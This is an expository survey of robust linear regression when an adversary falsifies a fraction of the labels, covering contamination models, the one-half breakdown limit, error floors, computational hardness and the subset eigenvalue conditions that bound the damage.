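# Robust regression under sparse adversarial label corruption: how much corruption can be tolerated and what can be guaranteed

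## Linear regression when some of the labels are false

Linear regression is the standard method for predicting one number, the *label*, from several others, the *features*. The label might be the sale price of a flat, and the features might be its floor area, its age and its distance from the city centre. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and fitting the model means choosing the weights from past examples whose labels are recorded. Robust regression is the study of how to choose the weights when some of the recorded labels are false. Someone may have changed a fraction of the labels by any amount, after seeing the rest of the data, in order to spoil the fit. The small errors found in every measurement do not count as false labels.

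*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) gives click fraud in advertising systems and fake ratings in recommendation systems as examples of false labels. In such cases, the company fitting the model can often record the features itself, but the labels come from strangers, some of whom have a stake in the result. This is the usual reason for studying false labels while assuming the features are correct.

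### Least squares and its weakness

Let $x_i$ be the list of $p$ features of data point $i$, let $y_i$ be its label, and let $w$ be a list of $p$ coefficients. The prediction is $x_i \cdot w$, the sum of each feature times its coefficient. The difference $y_i - x_i \cdot w$ between the observed label and the prediction is the *residual*. Least squares, the method that most software applies by default, picks the $w$ that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals.

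With a single feature and a line through the origin, the answer fits on one line:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \sum_i \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\cdot\frac{y_i}{x_i}.$$

The right-hand form shows that least squares averages the slopes $y_i/x_i$ that the points would give individually, with weights proportional to $x_i^2$. Points far from zero therefore count for much more than points near it. Adding $b$ to the label of point $i$ moves the slope by $x_i b/\sum_j x_j^2$, which can be arbitrarily large because $b$ is unbounded. With many features, too, one bad point can push the estimate arbitrarily far, as Karmalkar and Price (2018) note in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*.

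When Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805, he advised users to reject equations whose errors look "too large to be admissible" and determine the unknowns from the rest. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, quote the passage in translation and give finite-sample guarantees for an algorithm that follows it. Legendre's advice can fail because the errors come from a fit that the false labels have already distorted, so the largest errors may not belong to the false labels.

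Another remedy keeps all the data and changes the penalty. Least absolute deviations minimizes the sum of the absolute residuals, so doubling a residual doubles what it adds to the penalty, whereas in least squares it quadruples it. The method is older than least squares, and Karmalkar and Price trace it to Boscovich and Laplace in the eighteenth century. Robust statistics became its own field in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the 1980s it had regression methods that tolerate false data on almost half of the points. Karmalkar and Price point out that all known methods with this robustness need computing time exponential in the number of features. Much of the later work is on finding methods that are both fast and robust, and on proving theorems that hold at a finite sample size and not only in the limit.

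### The model

The model behind that work writes every label as a sum of three parts:

$$y_i = x_i \cdot w^* + \varepsilon_i + b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Here $w^*$ is the list of true coefficients to be estimated. Every label has *dense noise* $\varepsilon_i$, which is ordinary random error of typical size $\sigma$. The *corruption* $b_i$ is nonzero on at most $\alpha n$ of the $n$ points, where it may have any size and either sign. The fraction $\alpha$ is the *corruption index*.

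In the setup of Bhatia and colleagues, the features are fixed first. The true coefficients $w^*$ are then chosen, possibly with knowledge of the features, and noise is added to the labels. The adversary acts last. It sees the features, $w^*$, the uncorrupted labels, and the noise on each of them, then decides which labels to change and by how much. It can change at most $\alpha n$ labels and cannot change the features. The learner receives the features and the final labels but isn't told which labels are false. Many methods also need an upper bound on $\alpha$.

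Because the adversary moves last, it can make its false labels consistent with one another. If it picks other coefficients $\tilde w$ and sets $b_i = x_i \cdot (\tilde w - w^*)$ on the points it controls, those points fit $\tilde w$ exactly as well as the uncorrupted points fit $w^*$. This is why no method can succeed once $\alpha$ reaches one half.

The model has separate terms for the two label errors, $\varepsilon_i$ and $b_i$, because a learner can do different things about each. The dense noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages out, so on clean, well-behaved data the error of least squares is about $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$, which shrinks as data accumulate, though no method can remove the noise from any single label. Averaging does not help with the corruption $b_i$, because the adversary can make all its changes push in the same direction. But a learner who found the false labels could discard them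 and lose only a little data.

A single error term would also be hard to bound sensibly. A cap on the total size of the errors would rule out even one label with a very large error, while a count of the labels in error would equal $n$, since noise affects all of them. The two parts still interact, because changes of about the size of $\sigma$ can go undetected in the noise, so some error remains even with unlimited data.

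### A worked example

The simplest interesting case has one standard normal feature, a true coefficient $w^* = 1$ and no noise, so the uncorrupted points lie on the line $y = x$. The adversary sets the labels of the $\alpha n$ points with the largest $|x|$ to 0, so their corruptions are $b_i = -x_i$.

In the weighted average above, each changed point now contributes a slope of 0 where it used to contribute 1. So

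$$\hat w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{changed}} x_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} x_i^2}.$$

The slope falls by exactly the changed points' share of the sum of squares. These points have the largest squares, so an adversary who can only set labels to 0 cannot lower the slope more by choosing different points.

In a large sample the share follows from the normal distribution. Let $t$ be the cutoff beyond which a fraction $\alpha$ of the points lie, counting both sides, and let $\varphi$ be the normal density. The average of $x^2$ over all points is 1, and integration by parts gives the part of it that comes from beyond the cutoff:

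$$2\int_t^\infty x^2 \varphi(x)\,dx = 2t\varphi(t) + \alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ the cutoff is 1.960 and the density there is 0.0584. The share is $0.229 + 0.05 = 0.279$, and the slope drops to about 0.72. For $\alpha = 0.20$ the cutoff is 1.282, the density is 0.1755, the share is $0.450 + 0.20 = 0.650$, and the slope drops to about 0.35.

| Corruption index | Cutoff $t$ | Share of the sum of squares beyond $t$ | Least-squares slope | Slope if the zeros fall on random points |
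|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The last column shows how much of the harm comes from the choice of points. Setting a random 5 percent of the labels to zero reduces the slope by 5 percent, while setting the same number to zero in the worst places reduces it by 28 percent.

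This adversary could do much more damage. With 1,000 points, adding a million to one label at $x = 3$ would move the slope by about 3,000. A label of a million is easy to notice, however, while a screen for extreme labels would miss a label of 0, which is the average of all the labels. In Karmalkar and Price's worst case for least absolute deviations, the adversary also corrupts the points with the largest $|x \cdot v|$, where $v$ is the direction of the learner's error. The relevant quantity there is the corrupted points' share of the total $|x \cdot v|$, which is smaller than their share of the total $(x \cdot v)^2$.

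### Other adversaries

The adversary in this model is *adaptive*, meaning that it sees everything before it acts. An *oblivious* adversary must choose its corruptions without seeing the data. Suggala and colleagues formalize this by requiring the list of all the $b_i$ to be statistically independent of the features and the noise. An oblivious adversary cannot carry out the attack in the example because it does not know which points have large $|x|$, and it cannot set $b_i = -x_i$ without knowing $x_i$.

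*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of oblivious corruption. In one, the corruption is an error added to $x_i \cdot w^*$. In the other, a value chosen without regard to $x_i$ replaces the whole label, as in the last column of the table.

*Strong contamination* allows more than the adaptive adversary can do. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model in which at least a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of $n$ honest data points reach the learner unchanged and the rest may be anything, features included. Changing only labels is a special case, so a method that withstands strong contamination also withstands false labels at the same rate. However, a method that withstands false labels does not always withstand strong contamination. In the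 one-feature formula, a point's weight is proportional to $x_i^2$, and an adversary that controls the features can create a point with a large $|x|$ instead of having to find one.

The oldest of several intermediate models is Huber's contamination model from 1964, in which each point is drawn independently and has a fixed probability of coming from an arbitrary other distribution. *RobustLDS* (2026), a paper on learning dynamical systems, discusses Huber's model in its survey of earlier work, alongside strong contamination and a hybrid in which the adversary chooses which positions to corrupt without seeing the data but may look at all of it before choosing the corrupted values.

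| Adversary | How the false points are picked | What the false values may depend on | Features at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | blind | nothing in the data | no |
| Blind positions | blind | all the data | in some versions |
| Huber | by chance, at one rate for all points | nothing in the rest of the sample | yes |
| Equal-rate label corruption | by chance, at one rate for all points | the features of that point | no |
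| Adaptive | with all the data in view | all the data | no |
| Strong contamination | with all the data in view | all the data | yes |

The names vary between papers. Diakonikolas and colleagues use "adaptive" for the equal-rate model in the fourth row. In that model, every label has the same chance of being false whatever its $x$, and only the false value may depend on $x$. The attack in the example is impossible in this model because it puts all the false labels at large $|x|$.

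Under the equal-rate rule, Diakonikolas and colleagues construct an estimator whose error goes to zero even though a constant fraction of the labels stays false. It relies on the points that lie far out, where most labels are still correct. They prove that no method can do this once the corruption rate may vary with $x$. *RobustLDS* lists the results of Bhatia and colleagues and of Karmalkar and Price under strong contamination, although the features stay clean in both papers. For any theorem in this area, it is safer to check what the adversary sees and what it may change than to rely on the name of the contamination model.

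### Kinds of guarantee

*Exact recovery* means that the method finds $w^*$ with no error, which is possible only without dense noise. In the example with $\alpha = 0.20$, four fifths of the points lie exactly on one line, so a learner who finds that line knows the coefficient exactly. The hard part is finding $w^*$ quickly when there are many features.

With dense noise present, the next best guarantee is *bounded error*, meaning that the estimate stays within a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ of the truth whatever the adversary does. Bhatia and colleagues prove such a bound for their method. Once the algorithm has run long enough, the error is at most a constant times $\|\varepsilon\|_2/\sqrt n$, where $\|\varepsilon\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared noise terms. That sum is about $n\sigma^2$, so the bound is about a constant times $\sigma$ and does not shrink with more data.

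*Consistency* is the stronger property that the error goes to zero as $n$ grows. Suggala and colleagues prove consistency against an oblivious adversary, with an error of about $\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p/n}$ up to logarithmic factors. Consistency is impossible for any fixed $\alpha > 0$ when the adversary is adaptive and there is also dense noise.

Papers also differ in how they measure the error. Some use the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true coefficients. Others, including the one by Adil and colleagues, use the typical difference between the predictions that the estimated and true coefficients give on a new data point. The two measures agree when the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. They can differ greatly when some combination of features hardly varies, because a large error in that combination's coefficient then barely affects the predictions.

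How much corruption a method can tolerate is separate from how accurate it is. Tolerance is usually measured by the *breakdown point*, also called the *tolerable corruption index*, which Suggala and colleagues credit to Frank Hampel's 1971 work. It is the largest corruption index up to which the method's error is guaranteed to stay bounded, however much data there is. The ordinary average and least squares both have a breakdown point of zero, because a single extreme value can shift either by any amount. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

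A breakdown point depends on both the method and the adversary. The same method may tolerate nearly any amount of oblivious corruption but much less adaptive corruption. Many published breakdown points are also only proven lower bounds, so a method with a guarantee up to some $\alpha$ may tolerate more corruption than that.

Finally, guarantees differ in whether they hold for one *fixed* $w^*$ or for *all* $w^*$ at once. A guarantee for a fixed $w^*$ means that, for each $w^*$, the method succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random draw of the features. A guarantee for all $w^*$ is stronger because it means that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the same draw, the method succeeds for every $w^*$ simultaneously. Under the weaker guarantee, the draws on which the method fails may differ from one $w^*$ to another, so someone who picks $w^*$ after seeing the features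 may be able to find one for which the method fails. A laboratory that measures its patients' features once and then fits fifty different outcomes to them needs the stronger guarantee, unless it accepts a total failure probability of up to $50\delta$.

Bhatia and colleagues prove the stronger form, as do Karmalkar and Price. Some earlier results tolerated false labels on almost all points, but Bhatia and colleagues observe that these held only for a fixed $w^*$ and an oblivious adversary. A proof must also cover every set of $\alpha n$ points at once, not just a typical set, because an adaptive adversary will corrupt whichever set suits it best in the given sample.

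### Sub-Gaussian features

In the example, the damage at $\alpha = 0.05$ was 28 percent because the outermost 5 percent of a normal sample hold 28 percent of the sum of squares. This share would be larger for a distribution that produces extreme values more often, so theorems about false labels need some condition on the features. The most common condition is that the features are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that for any direction $v$, the projection $x \cdot v$ has tails no heavier than a normal variable's, up to a constant scale.

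Bhatia and colleagues state the condition through moments. The features are sub-Gaussian if

$$K = \sup_{\|v\|_2 = 1}\ \sup_{q \ge 1}\ \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,|x \cdot v|^q\right)^{1/q}}{\sqrt q}$$

is finite, and $K$, the sub-Gaussian norm, serves as the scale. The numerator measures the size of $x \cdot v$ with more and more weight on extreme values as $q$ increases. For a normal variable it grows like $\sqrt q$, which the denominator cancels. An equivalent form, up to the value of the constant $c > 0$, bounds the tails directly:

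$$\Pr\left(|x \cdot v| > s\right) \le 2\exp\left(-c\,s^2/K^2\right) \quad \text{for every } s > 0 \text{ and every unit vector } v.$$

Suggala and colleagues use another definition of sub-Gaussian, which they apply to the noise. A variable $z$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z} \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$. For variables with mean zero, all three definitions describe the same class, but their constants differ.

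Normal features satisfy the condition regardless of their correlations, and so do bounded features, such as answers coded as plus or minus 1. The Laplace distribution does not satisfy it, because its moments grow like $q$ and the condition allows growth only like $\sqrt q$. Student's $t$ and the Cauchy distribution are even further from satisfying it, because their high moments are infinite.

The sub-Gaussian condition limits large feature values but allows arbitrarily small ones. For example, a feature that equals zero on every data point is sub-Gaussian, but no method could learn its coefficient. Theorems for sub-Gaussian features therefore also require the features to vary in every direction, which means that the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is greater than zero.

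## What no learner can achieve: the limit of one half and the smallest possible error

However long a learner runs, it can tolerate only a certain number of false labels, and even with fewer, it cannot reduce its error below a certain level. The proofs of both limits use Le Cam's two-point method, which takes two different sets of true coefficients and shows that the adversary can make the data look the same under both.

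### Why one half is the end

The adversary can pick any other coefficients $\tilde w$ and make its false labels fit them by adding $x_i \cdot (\tilde w - w^*)$ to each label it corrupts. Suppose it does this to a random half of the points.

Now suppose $\tilde w$ is the truth and the adversary moves a random half of the labels to $w^*$ in the same way. The learner again receives data in which a random half of the labels follow $w^*$ and the rest follow $\tilde w$, with ordinary noise on all of them. Since the data have the same distribution in both cases, so does the learner's answer. No answer can be less than half the distance between $w^*$ and $\tilde w$ from both of them, so in at least one of the two cases the learner's error is at least that large at least half the time. The adversary can place $\tilde w$ as far from $w^*$ as it likes, so the error has no bound. Knowing $\alpha$ or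 $\sigma$, or having more data, doesn't help the learner.

The adversary in this attack picks its points blindly and never looks at the noise, so the limit also applies when chance decides which labels are corrupted. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data points with different known probabilities of being corrupted, and note that estimation is in general impossible once every probability is at least one half. An oblivious adversary can't run this attack, because the amount it must add to each label depends on $x_i$.

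A learner with extra information can tolerate corruption beyond one half. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small number of trusted data points, combined with a large and mostly unreliable sample, is enough for a consistent estimate. The trusted points let the learner tell $w^*$ from $\tilde w$. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, mention list-decodable learning, where the learner returns a short list of candidates and succeeds if one of them is close to the truth.

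### An exact count when there is no noise

When fewer than half the labels are corrupted, the correct labels are in the majority, but that is not always enough to identify the true model. With many features, a false model can agree with the true one on some of the points, so the adversary doesn't need to corrupt those labels to make the false model fit them.

*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for any set of features. Suppose there is no dense noise and the adversary may change up to $q$ labels. Two candidates are *confusable* if some set of labels is within $q$ changes of both candidates' predictions. This happens exactly when their predictions differ on at most $2q$ points.

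If the two candidates' predictions differ on at most $2q$ points, we can split those points into two groups of at most $q$, labeling one group with the first candidate's predictions and the other with the second's. Each candidate then disagrees with these labels on at most $q$ points. Conversely, if the same labels are within $q$ changes of both sets of predictions, those predictions differ on at most $2q$ points.

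For independent normal features the count depends only on $n$ and $p$. With probability one, any $p$ of the feature vectors are linearly independent, so two different candidates can agree on at most $p-1$ points. They therefore differ on at least $n-p+1$ points, and they are never confusable as long as

$$2q \le n - p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \le \frac{n-p}{2}.$$

Halder and colleagues trace this part of the result to a 2005 theorem by Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao. Up to the threshold, the learner can find $w^*$ by searching for the coefficients that disagree with the fewest labels. The guarantee covers every $w^*$ at once.

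When $n = 1000$ and $p = 100$, the threshold is 450. The adversary does best by choosing 99 points and a direction $v$ perpendicular to all 99 feature vectors. The false model $w^* + v$ then predicts correctly on those 99 points and wrongly on the other 901. If the adversary changes 450 of the 901 labels to match the false model, that model fits $99 + 450 = 549$ labels and the true model $w^*$ fits $99 + 451 = 550$, so the search returns $w^*$. With 451 changes, the counts are reversed and the search returns the false model.

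Halder and colleagues also prove that the change at the threshold is abrupt. For normal features, a learner that must be right in every case can recover all of $w^*$ with 450 false labels, but with 451 it can't recover any part of it, not even one coefficient or weighted sum of coefficients. This is because a quantity that the data always determine must take the same value at $w^*$ and at $w^* + v$, for every direction $v$ that the adversary can exploit. There are enough such directions to reach any coefficients from any others in a series of steps, so the quantity has to be constant.

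"Can't recover any part" describes what can be guaranteed, and a particular data set may still narrow the candidates considerably. With 451 false labels, any acceptable candidate must fit at least 549 labels, and any two candidates can have at most 99 of those labels in common. Three candidates would therefore need at least $3 \times 549 - 3 \times 99 = 1350$ labels, more than the 1,000 available. So at most two candidates remain, but they can be arbitrarily far apart because the adversary may multiply $v$ by any number.

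### Partial recovery when data points repeat

Normally distributed features never repeat, but features in real data often do. Halder and colleagues show that repetition can make some coefficients recoverable even when others are not. In one of their examples, three data points measure the first coefficient directly, two measure the second, and one of the five labels may be false. The first coefficient can always be recovered, because at least two of its three labels are correct and agree. If the two labels for the second coefficient disagree, the data cannot show which is correct.

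Another example has five data points and five coefficients. Let $s$ be the average of the first three coefficients and $t$ the average of the last two. The correct labels are

$$s,\quad t,\quad s+t,\quad s,\quad t.$$

No learner could find the five separate coefficients, even from correct labels, because the labels depend only on $s$ and $t$. But a learner can recover both averages even if any one label is false. If the two labels for $s$ disagree, one of them is false, so the labels for $t$ are correct and subtracting $t$ from the third label gives $s$. If the third label is false, the two pairs still agree and give $s$ and $t$ directly.

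In general, a learner can be sure of a weighted sum of the coefficients only if the data still determine it after any $2q$ points are deleted. Halder and colleagues prove this and call the set of all sums that meet this condition the *robust subspace*. It is the whole space when exact recovery is possible and contains only zero when no nonzero weighted sum can be recovered.

Having many data points doesn't guarantee a large robust subspace. In one simulation, Halder and colleagues drew 3,600 data points at random, with repetition, from 512 mutually perpendicular feature vectors. The coefficient a vector measures is safe only if that vector appears more than $2q$ times. With eight false labels only one vector met this condition, and with nine none did. Normally distributed features with the same $n$ and $p$ would allow exact recovery with 1,544 false labels, because every data point would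 carry information about every coefficient, while here each coefficient depended on about seven points.

### The error floor with dense noise

The threshold of 450 relies on counting exact matches between labels and predictions. Once every label carries some noise, there are no exact matches to count, and a false model that matches one fewer label than the true model in the noiseless case becomes indistinguishable from it. Models close to the true one are also hard to rule out, because the adversary can hide small changes in the noise.

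The simplest case has one standard normal feature and normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For this case, an elementary calculation gives the smallest possible error, including the constant, which the published theorems leave unspecified. The calculation compares two possible slopes, $w$ and $w + d$, and finds the largest $d$ for which the adversary can still disguise the difference.

The calculation uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It also equals the smallest fraction of draws that someone must change to turn one distribution into the other.

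For a fixed $x$, the label is normal with mean $wx$ under one slope and $(w+d)x$ under the other. The total variation distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $m$ apart is $2\Phi(m/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here $m = d|x|$, so the distance is zero at $x = 0$, where both slopes give the same mean, and approaches 1 as $|x|$ grows.

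Next, average over $x$. The features have the same distribution under both slopes, so the overall distance is the average of the distances at each $x$. Write $a = d/2\sigma$ and let $z$ be a standard normal variable independent of $x$. Then $2\Phi(a|x|) - 1$ is the probability that $|z| \le a|x|$, and averaging over $x$ gives the probability that $|z/x| \le a$. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, for which this probability is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan a$. So

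$$\mathrm{TV}(d) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Whichever slope is true, the adversary can make the labels follow the even mixture of the two distributions. The mixture is halfway between them, so this requires changing only a fraction $\mathrm{TV}(d)/2$ of the labels, half of what it would take to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary replaces some of the labels that are more likely under the true slope with labels drawn from the range that is more likely under the false slope. A budget of $\alpha$ is enough when $\mathrm{TV}(d) = 2\alpha$.

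The learner then sees the same distribution whichever slope is true, and no answer can be closer than $d/2$ to both slopes. Solving $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(d/2\sigma) = 2\alpha$ gives

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{d}{2} \;=\; \sigma\tan(\pi\alpha).$$

One step holds only approximately in a finite sample, because the attack changes $\alpha n$ labels on average and the actual number varies. With 10,000 points and $\alpha = 0.05$, the average is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22. To avoid changing more than $\alpha n$ labels, the adversary must aim for a fraction below $\alpha$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound holds in the limit of large samples. Peng and Neykov make the same allowance in their proof for estimating the mean of a normal distribution.

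With one normal feature, the floor can't be raised, because the median of the ratios $y_i/x_i$ reaches it exactly. Without corruption, these ratios equal $w^*$ plus $\sigma$ times a Cauchy variable. By changing a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels, the adversary can push their median up at most to the $\tfrac12 + \alpha$ quantile of the clean ratios, which is $\sigma\tan(\pi\alpha)$ above $w^*$. With many features, it is harder to design a fast algorithm whose error is even of the right order of magnitude.

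| Corruption index | Error floor for a slope, $\sigma\tan(\pi\alpha)$ | Straight-line approximation, $\pi\alpha\sigma$ | Error floor for a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031σ | 0.031σ | 0.025σ |
| 0.05 | 0.158σ | 0.157σ | 0.126σ |
| 0.20 | 0.727σ | 0.628σ | 0.524σ |
| 0.40 | 3.08σ | 1.26σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.49 | 31.8σ | 1.54σ | 2.33σ |

The floor is close to $\pi\alpha\sigma$ for small $\alpha$ and grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half. It is proportional to $\sigma$, so it is zero when there is no noise, which agrees with the exact count above. It holds for any number of uncorrelated standard normal features, because the adversary can use two candidates that differ in a single coefficient.

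The last column comes from the same argument applied to the mean of a normal distribution, where the floor is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac12 + \alpha)$ and the ordinary median reaches it. The argument is old in that setting. *Lower Bounds for Contamination Bias* (He and Simpson, 1993) proves a general bound for a wide class of parametric families, and a classical optimality result for the median is a special case. Peng and Neykov show that as $\alpha$ approaches one half, the square of the floor for a mean grows only like the logarithm of $1/(1-2\alpha)$. The floor for a slope grows much faster because points near $x = 0$ barely distinguish between even very different slopes, so the adversary can leave almost all of those points alone and corrupt more labels elsewhere.

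### How this compares with the published floor

The published results give the order of magnitude, $\alpha\sigma$, without the factor $\pi$ or the growth near one half. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the smallest possible error is of order $\sigma(\sqrt{p/n} + \alpha)$ when the features are clean and normal and the corruption rate may vary with $x$, for $\alpha$ below some constant. Their adversary is weaker than the one in the calculation because it doesn't see the noise. It can't pick out the labels that most need changing, so for small $\alpha$ it must change about twice as many to hide the same difference in slope. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, state a lower bound of order $\alpha\sigma$ for an adversary that may corrupt whole data points, even with unlimited data.

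*Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (2023) studies the same case as the calculation, with false labels and one normal feature, and concludes that no method can keep its expected error below $\alpha\sigma$ on every problem. Its proof compares a slope of 0 with a slope of $\alpha$. An estimate of $\alpha/2$ is off by only $\alpha/2$ in either case, so this pair of slopes supports only roughly half of the stated bound. The two slopes in the calculation are about $2\pi\alpha\sigma$ apart, which is far enough to support the full bound.

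The smallest possible error also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) assumes only that the noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, and finds a squared error of order $\alpha\sigma^2$, or an error of order $\sqrt\alpha\,\sigma$. At 1 percent corruption that is $0.1\sigma$, up to a constant, compared with $0.031\sigma$ for normal noise.

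A small example shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose the true prediction is a constant, and the labels are 0 except for a fraction $\alpha$ that equal $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$. The labels have mean $\sqrt\alpha\,\sigma$ and variance just under $\sigma^2$. If the adversary sets the rare large labels to 0, the data are identical to noiseless data with a true mean of 0. Normal noise has hardly any errors this large for the adversary to erase.

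### Why more data does not help

The error floor $\sigma\tan(\pi\alpha)$ does not depend on the sample size, because a larger sample brings proportionally more false labels and the two slopes still produce the same distribution of data. This is why no method is consistent against an adaptive adversary when $\alpha$ is fixed and there is dense noise. With one feature and 1,000 clean points, the ordinary sampling error is about $\sigma/\sqrt{1000} = 0.032\sigma$, nearly the same as the floor at 1 percent corruption. At that corruption level, a learner therefore gains little from collecting far more than 1,000 points.

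Each false label also effectively removes two points from the sample, because it wastes one and cancels a correct one. Peng and Neykov prove that, for estimating the mean of a normal distribution, $n$ points of which $q$ are corrupted are at least as hard to learn from as $n - 2q$ clean points, up to a factor of two in the squared error. Similarly, exact recovery from normal features without noise needs $n - 2q \ge p$.

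The attack depends on being free to choose where the false labels go. At a given $x$, the adversary changes a fraction $\Phi(d|x|/2\sigma) - \tfrac12$ of the labels. For $\alpha = 0.20$ that is none of them at $x = 0$, about 27 percent at $|x| = 1$ and about 43 percent at $|x| = 2$. An adversary held to 20 percent at every $x$ can't do this, and the points far from zero give it away. This is the gap that Diakonikolas and colleagues use to get a consistent estimator in their equal-rate model. (An oblivious adversary leaves even more room for consistency.)

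Diakonikolas and colleagues report that their estimator has a smaller error than the lower bound of order $\alpha\sigma$ that an earlier paper by Chinot claimed for the equal-rate model. They found that the construction in Chinot's proof changes the distribution of the features, which the model doesn't allow. The lower bound is correct for an adversary that may vary its corruption rate with $x$.

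Consistency in the equal-rate model is slow, however. The best possible error there is of order

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac pn} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\log(n\alpha^2/p + e)}}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a million data points per feature, the square root in the denominator is about 3, so the error falls only to roughly a third of $\alpha\sigma$, up to constants.

### Limits on computing time

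The results so far concern only the information in the data and assume a learner with unlimited time. The search that tolerates 450 false labels out of 1,000 is computationally infeasible. A learner could fit every set of 100 points exactly and count how many other labels each fit matches, but there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ such sets. Drawing sets at random is faster, because a single set without false labels reveals $w^*$, but only about one draw in $10^{28}$ produces such a set.

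With dense noise, the natural version of the search is exact trimming. It chooses the coefficients $w$ and the set $S$ of points to keep, both at once, so as to solve

$$\min_{w,\;|S| = (1-\alpha)n}\ \sum_{i \in S}(y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2.$$

Peter Rousseeuw proposed this estimator in 1984 under the name *least trimmed squares*. Suggala and colleagues describe the direct method, which runs least squares on every subset of the required size and keeps the best fit. For $n = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.45$, there are about $10^{297}$ such subsets.

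A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to handle every case. Suggala and colleagues note that exact trimming is NP-hard in general, and Bhatia and colleagues say the same of reformulations of it. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Halder and colleagues prove that computing the robust subspace is NP-hard too. For arbitrary features, even deciding whether a given number of false labels rules out exact recovery is hard.

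NP-hardness concerns the worst possible features, so it doesn't show that typical features are hard. For normal features, the formula $(n-p)/2$ immediately gives the answer to the question about exact recovery. A fast method may therefore succeed on well-behaved features without contradicting any of these theorems, although it may tolerate fewer false labels than exhaustive search.

For random features, the evidence of hardness comes instead from proofs that a broad class of algorithms must fail. This is usually the class of *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages and include many standard methods, such as gradient descent. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that in the equal-rate model, no such algorithm can get its error below a constant times $\alpha\sigma$ with polynomial resources. Their consistent estimator has to search over all directions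 in feature space, while least absolute deviations is fast and achieves an error of order $\sigma(\sqrt{p/n} + \alpha)$.

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart find a different gap when whole data points may be false and the covariance of the features is unknown. About $p/\alpha^2$ points contain enough information to achieve an error of order $\alpha\sigma$. But a polynomial-time statistical query algorithm whose sample size grows more slowly than $p^2$ has an error of order at least $\sqrt\alpha\,\sigma$.

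## Why sub-Gaussian features limit the damage

Fast methods have guarantees when the features spread influence over many data points, because then even the most influential few percent of the points have a limited effect on the fit. The more evenly the influence is spread, the more false labels such a method can tolerate.

### Two conditions on every subset

Suppose a learner has discarded some points and runs least squares on the rest, a set $S$ that still contains some false labels. Let $X$ be the $p \times n$ matrix whose columns are the data points, and let $X_S$ contain only the columns in $S$. Without dense noise, the error of the fit is

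$$\hat w - w^* = (X_S X_S^\top)^{-1} X_S b_S.$$

Here $X_S b_S$ is the combined pull of the remaining false labels. The inverse matrix reduces this pull, and reduces it more when the points in $S$ vary a lot. For every unit vector $v$,

$$v^\top X_S X_S^\top v = \sum_{i \in S} (x_i \cdot v)^2,$$

so the smallest eigenvalue of $X_S X_S^\top$ is the sum of squares in the direction where the points in $S$ vary least. The largest eigenvalue is the sum of squares in the direction where they vary most.

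Bhatia and colleagues base their guarantees on the extremes of these eigenvalues over all sets of a given size:

$$\lambda_\gamma = \min_{|S| = \gamma n} \lambda_{\min}(X_S X_S^\top), \qquad \Lambda_\gamma = \max_{|S| = \gamma n} \lambda_{\max}(X_S X_S^\top).$$

The condition $\lambda_\gamma > 0$ is called *subset strong convexity* at level $\gamma$, and the upper limit $\Lambda_\gamma$ is called *subset strong smoothness*. The names come from optimization, where they refer to the least and greatest curvature of a loss function. Here the loss is the squared error on $S$.

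Strong convexity protects against throwing away too much information. If the learner discards $\beta n$ points, $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ measures how firmly the remaining points still determine the coefficients. If it is zero, two different models can agree on every point the learner keeps. Strong smoothness protects against a few points with a very strong pull, since no $\beta n$ points can have a sum of squares above $\Lambda_\beta$ in any direction. If at most $\beta n$ false labels remain in $S$, the two constants together give

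$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{\Lambda_\beta}}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}\,\|b_S\|_2.$$

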